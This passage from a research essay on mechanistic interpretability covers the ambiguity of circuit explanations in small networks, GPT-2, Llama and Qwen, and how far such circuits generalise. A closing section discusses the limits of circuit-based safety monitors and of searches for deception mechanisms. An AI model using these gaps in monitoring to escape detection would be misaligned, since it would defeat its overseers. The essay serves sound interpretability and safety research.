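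As one check on the apparent variable, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the model's activations around the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 in either direction along the other diagonal. When they did the same for subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

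They also removed the two dimensions. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that it barely needed them to add, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. More persuasively, the researchers trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9, and succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. With 7, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 84. Nothing in arithmetic connects carrying a 1 with a change of 7, so the same method's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable. The model may still have one, stored in a form that these maps don't capture.

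Stating the input domain doesn't help here, because the model gives the right answers on nearly all the sums and the proposed algorithm is a sensible way to add. The same kind of map also matched the model to algorithms that nobody believes it uses, which showed that the original match was weak evidence. Testing such algorithms is a useful control for any claim that a network implements a particular algorithm.

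Researchers disagree about whether such matches are always spurious. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described "interpretability illusions", in which a map combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using an ineffective direction needn't make an explanation wrong, since a real variable could lie partly along one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that reply but think their cases are different, because each joins two properties that the model handles independently. The argument is convincing for gender and verb number, but for carrying and adding 10, which a competent adder might well connect, it depends on the checks above.

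### Many explanations of one small network

Ambiguity can arise even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and they matched variables directly to neurons, without rotations.

They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR correctly when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, so that every neuron's label followed from the labels of the neurons before it. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. This count excludes readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, and those that spread a gate over several neurons.

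Perhaps it isn't surprising that there are so many of these readings, since they only have to satisfy something like the simple mapping account, with no interventions. Méloux and colleagues therefore also ran a test that started from algorithms and used interchange interventions. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The researchers tested just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So a perfect score under intervention isn't enough to identify which algorithm this network uses or where in the network it runs.

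They repeated the searches with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of readings found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

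The ambiguity found for XOR, which has only four binary inputs, persisted with a larger set of inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few small layers, using the activations that real images produced there. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of those layers. They couldn't search the rest of the network, and their result doesn't show how many explanations a large language model would have.

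Some of these explanations could be true together. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may contain two parts that can each compute XOR. Showing that a circuit can produce the behaviour alone doesn't show that the whole network relies on it. Two different algorithms for the same network are harder to reconcile, especially if each is meant to describe the steps the network takes to reach its answer.

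Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation might not matter if the purpose is practical. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. However, the two formulations agree in every case, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs that researchers used to test them. If the engineer needs predictions about other inputs, she has to choose between explanations that fit her existing tests equally well.

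## Whether circuit claims hold on new inputs

When several explanations fit the same tests, researchers can choose between them by trying other kinds of input. Those who have done this with language models have often found that an explanation held only for the kind of text used to develop it.

### A neuron with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT's last layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, each collection on its own would have suggested a simple account of the neuron. The top questions from Quora asked what a song means, the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and the top sentences from novels described characters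 taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

Two annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen BERT neurons. Both found one in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random, and each neuron averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But random combinations of neurons showed patterns about as often (82%), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that BERT uses a neuron to detect anything.

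Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction in a region are therefore often close together and share a topic. They call a direction that is meaningful only within one region a *dataset-level* concept, and one that is meaningful everywhere a *global* concept. For about a quarter of the word-neuron pairs they examined, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within a single collection. Only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Physiologists had a similar problem with the retina, where testing a cell with white noise and with natural scenes led to different accounts of it.

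### Two circuits in GPT-2

Bolukbasi and colleagues only observed activations. Work on circuits also uses interventions, but researchers still have to choose the *prompts*, the texts they give the model. In a well-known example, GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for this task and a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit consists of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

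In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. They also wrote prompts with a third mention of Mary. For 200 prompts of each kind, they compared the whole model with the circuit alone, replacing all activity outside the circuit with average values. They scored both by the natural logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one.

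| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompt) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

When both names appear twice, the model still favours Mary by about 8 to 1, so it can't be relying only on the three-step algorithm. The circuit also does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their test, which averaged away everything outside the circuit. The heads that detect repetition then received information only from the second mention of John, so they could detect only that John was repeated, which happened to lead to the right answer. In the whole model, one of the later heads divides its attention between the second John and the second Mary.

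Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found all the original heads again. The connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% when Mary was mentioned twice and 85% when she was mentioned three times. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its parts but not of the algorithm. On the original prompts, "the name that appears once" and "the name that isn't the giver's" always pick out the same person, so we can't tell from the model's answers which rule it follows, just as we can't tell whether a gate is OR or XOR if it never receives two 1s.

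The other early circuit compares numbers. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured this by subtracting the total probability of invalid endings from that of valid ones, and the model scored 81.7%. It still scored 72.7% when they gave only the circuit the real year and gave the rest of the network the same sentence with a starting year ending in 01. When they swapped the two inputs, so that only the circuit received the 01 year, the score fell to −36.6%.

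This is good evidence for sentences built from one template, with 120 nouns and starting years ending in 02 to 98. Hanna and colleagues also found the circuit active on other prompts that call for a larger number, and on some that call for a smaller one, where it led to wrong answers. They place the mechanism between memorisation and real mathematical competence. Finding this circuit active on a new prompt is therefore some evidence of how GPT-2 will answer, but not that it will answer correctly.

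### Variants of a single task

The largest recent comparison covers three models and four tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used GPT-2 small and two models with seven or eight billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were naming the recipient, recalling which object is in which box, adding, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants that kept each task the same but changed the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, and 200 others to test it. Their measure is

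faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole model's score − baseline),

where the baseline is the score when every part of the circuit receives its activity from an altered prompt.

Rai and colleagues then tested each circuit on related variants of the same task, and counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They transferred both ways for all nine pairs in the repeated-sequence task, but for only 28 of the 101 pairs in the box task. In Qwen, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

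The seven double failures are the best evidence that a model handles two variants by different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, the two may only overlap, or a circuit limited to 5% of the connections may have left out a part that matters more for the other variant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also describes how two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful on the same prompts, so different connections don't always mean different mechanisms.

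Searching for a circuit on a wider range of prompts can combine separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues, for example, searched for a single circuit in Llama using a mix of addition prompts and box prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

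The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but 98% of its connections belong to at least one of the two separate circuits, so it looks like two mechanisms combined. This can't be seen from its scores. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. Their grouping mostly separated the variants in the seven double failures, but for the other pairs the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. So a network's activity can help show where one mechanism's domain ends, at least when the difference is large.

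When faithfulness is an average, a circuit can be approximately faithful over a distribution of prompts but unfaithful on some subset of them. For example, a circuit that scores 1 on ninety prompts and 0 on ten averages 0.9, but it explains nothing about those ten. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* nonetheless treats a circuit that is approximately faithful over the distribution as faithful on every subset.

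Scores for single prompts can vary widely. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a measure of *un*faithfulness rose from 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections to about 80 for a larger circuit, although adding connections should bring a circuit closer to the whole model. The paper attributes most bad scores of this kind to how the measure behaves rather than to missing connections. Researchers should report the spread of scores as well as the average, but a bad score on one prompt doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism there.

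### One adder for numbers and months

Some mechanisms serve several tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents months in a circle, but it does not answer by moving around that circle.

Their definition of causal abstraction is unusually clear about its domain, a set *D* of input pairs. Each pair has a base and a source, and the algorithm must pass the interchange test for every pair. A list of prompts doesn't fully define the test, because it leaves out which prompts supply values to which. Their 288 month questions allow 82,944 ordered pairs. If the two questions in every pair named the same month, replacing the base's month with the source's would change nothing, and the test would give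 no evidence about where the model stores the month.

Feucht and colleagues located the variables separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, then moved values between tasks. A value from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a month question with "February". A value from the August question made it complete an addition with 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, that help to add in all four tasks. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping these 28 and switching off the layer's other neurons gave 86% accuracy.

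The explanation also accounts for mistakes. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was more. This gap is expected if the model has to convert 14 into 2, whereas a model that moves round a circle should do equally well past December. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of transfers into an addition prompt produced the correct sum, here 30, so the model could often add the numbers but not convert the result to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", and they warn against assuming that other models work the same way.

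### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar prompts

If a model uses the same algorithm for new prompts, checking for the algorithm's variables should help predict whether its answers are right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used distributed alignment search to locate a variable on familiar prompts. For each new prompt, they recorded the variable's value, inserted it into the model's runs on several familiar prompts it had answered correctly, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had to the new prompt. If it did, the variable was enough to produce that answer, and the model had probably used the same algorithm on the new prompt.

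The researchers measured how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. On familiar prompts in dollars, a standard probe of the activations at the prompt's last word scored 0.955 and the causal method scored 0.907. When they changed the currency to lira, the probe fell to 0.627 and the causal method only to 0.856. On the recipient task with names in another language, the causal method scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. Across five tasks and ten such changes, the causal method scored highest eight times and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

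This is the most direct evidence so far that locating an algorithm's variables helps with inputs outside the original set. But the changes were fairly mild, and each kept the task the same. The method's advantage was also smaller on a broad multiple-choice exam, where Huang and colleagues knew little about the mechanism beyond the format of the questions. Some variables in early layers passed nearly every interchange test but predicted poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily even when its final answer is wrong.

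The method also needs the new prompt before it can predict anything. It tests whether that prompt seems to belong to the algorithm's domain, rather than mapping the domain in advance. That could be enough for a monitor, which examines prompts as they arrive.

### Does generalisation remove the domain?

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation of intelligent behaviour should help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she first compares each pair separately. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the explanation implies that she can do the task with arrows too. If she can't, Geiger and colleagues conclude that her internal state represents at best "sameness within some limited domain".

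They don't make generalisation part of the definition of implementation, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm over a narrow set of inputs may be true without explaining much. They allow that causal abstraction would be enough to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. But we usually see only a sample of a system's behaviour, we may want to know how further training will change it, and the task is often vaguely defined.

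This persuasively explains why some true claims about implementation are more useful than others, but those claims still depend on a domain, even if it is a larger one. If the child succeeds with arrows, we have evidence for a claim about shapes, faces and arrows, but we still don't know whether she would succeed with musical notes. "Any two things she can tell apart" is also a domain, defined by a rule instead of a list. "Any instance of the task" is a domain only once somebody has decided what counts as an instance.

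Finding a network's algorithm can still let a modest set of tests support a claim about a very large domain. Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects, with 100 possibilities for each pair. If we check only its answers, we have to test all 10,000 combinations. If it reduces each pair to "same" or "different" and its later steps use nothing else, we need to check only 200 labels and the four ways of combining them. A new kind of object adds a few more labels to check.

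Checking the labels alone is enough only if the later steps use nothing else, and whether that holds can depend on the inputs. In the hand-built network for the pairs task, for example, some fractional inputs received the right labels, but the later comparison still gave the wrong answer. Tests on unfamiliar inputs also guard against labels that work only on the data used to fit them. Alignment maps for an untrained model, for instance, failed on names that were not in that data.

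An explanation of a system has to hold on new inputs even if the system gives wrong answers on them. GPT-2 also uses its number comparison on prompts where it gives wrong answers, and an explanation that predicts those errors is better than one that says the model understands "greater than". Feucht and colleagues' account of the months has this advantage because it explains why the model does worse after December.

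### What follows for safety claims

Suppose a developer reports that a model has a circuit for recognising requests for help with making weapons. Testing a few hundred prompts can show that the circuit does this on similar prompts. A monitor that reads the circuit requires more evidence, because it has to work on whatever users send. If a circuit for recalling the first object in a list can fail to recall the eighth, the developer should at least test requests with different wording, in other languages and inside longer conversations.

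Showing that a model lacks a mechanism is harder. A search that finds no circuit for deceiving users covers only the prompts the researchers tried and the kinds of circuit their method can detect. Most methods also average each connection's importance over all the prompts. If a connection matters on only one prompt in a thousand, its average importance is about a thousandth of its importance on that prompt, and a search that keeps the top 5% of connections will probably discard it. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover such rarely used mechanisms.

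Behavioural tests have the same limitation. If a model never misbehaves on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts from that source. A service that answers ten million similar prompts a day could still fail almost 10,000 times daily. The calculation assumes that future prompts come from the same source, which is false if someone is looking for prompts that cause failures. Knowing the mechanism could help testers choose which prompts to try. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

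### Ways to state the domain

The simplest way to specify the inputs is to name the dataset and describe how it was made, including what was left out. Hanna and colleagues, for example, report that they excluded years such as 1700 because GPT-2 reads them as a single unit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the domain part of their definitions by defining a task as a chosen set of strings. They conclude that a large and a small Pythia model share an interpretation on the recipient task, which they sampled with 200 sentences. Someone who studies the small model to learn about the large one can rely on the result only for that task.

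Researchers can also hold out whole families of inputs. If they divide the prompts from one template at random, the test prompts will closely resemble those used to find the circuit. Holding out a sentence structure, a language or a set of names is a stricter test. They should choose these families before the search begins, for the same reason that a specification should come before a mapping. Once they revise a circuit because it failed on a family, that family no longer counts as new.

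A more formal approach is to specify an input distribution and an error rate. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require each step of an explanation to match the network's internal state on all but a fraction *ε* of inputs from a stated distribution. The network's answer must also usually stay the same when the explanation's version of a step replaces the original. They test the steps in sequence as well as separately, because ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on as many as 10%. They estimate *ε* from a sample and report a confidence interval.

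Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a small network that decides whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Their domain is formulas with ten two-term clauses and at most five variables. The network appears to try out assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, but fifty would have about 10¹⁵, so readers of the stated domain should not expect the explanation to extend that far.

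An exhaustive test or a proof removes the chance that a sample missed a failure. Feucht and colleagues could run all 10,000 of their ordinary sums. The hand-built network has 1.6 billion possible inputs if each of its four numbers is a whole number from 0 to 199, but nobody has to run them, because its formula shows that it is right on all of them. The proof is this short because we understand how the network works.

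A similar proof for a language model would have to bound the effect of every part outside the proposed mechanism, for every input in the set. Adding up the worst case for thousands of parts could give a bound too weak to be useful, even if those worst cases never occur together. A proof also needs an exact description of the inputs, such as "every sum of two numbers up to 100." "Every request for medical advice" is too vague, so claims about such requests will still have to rely on samples.
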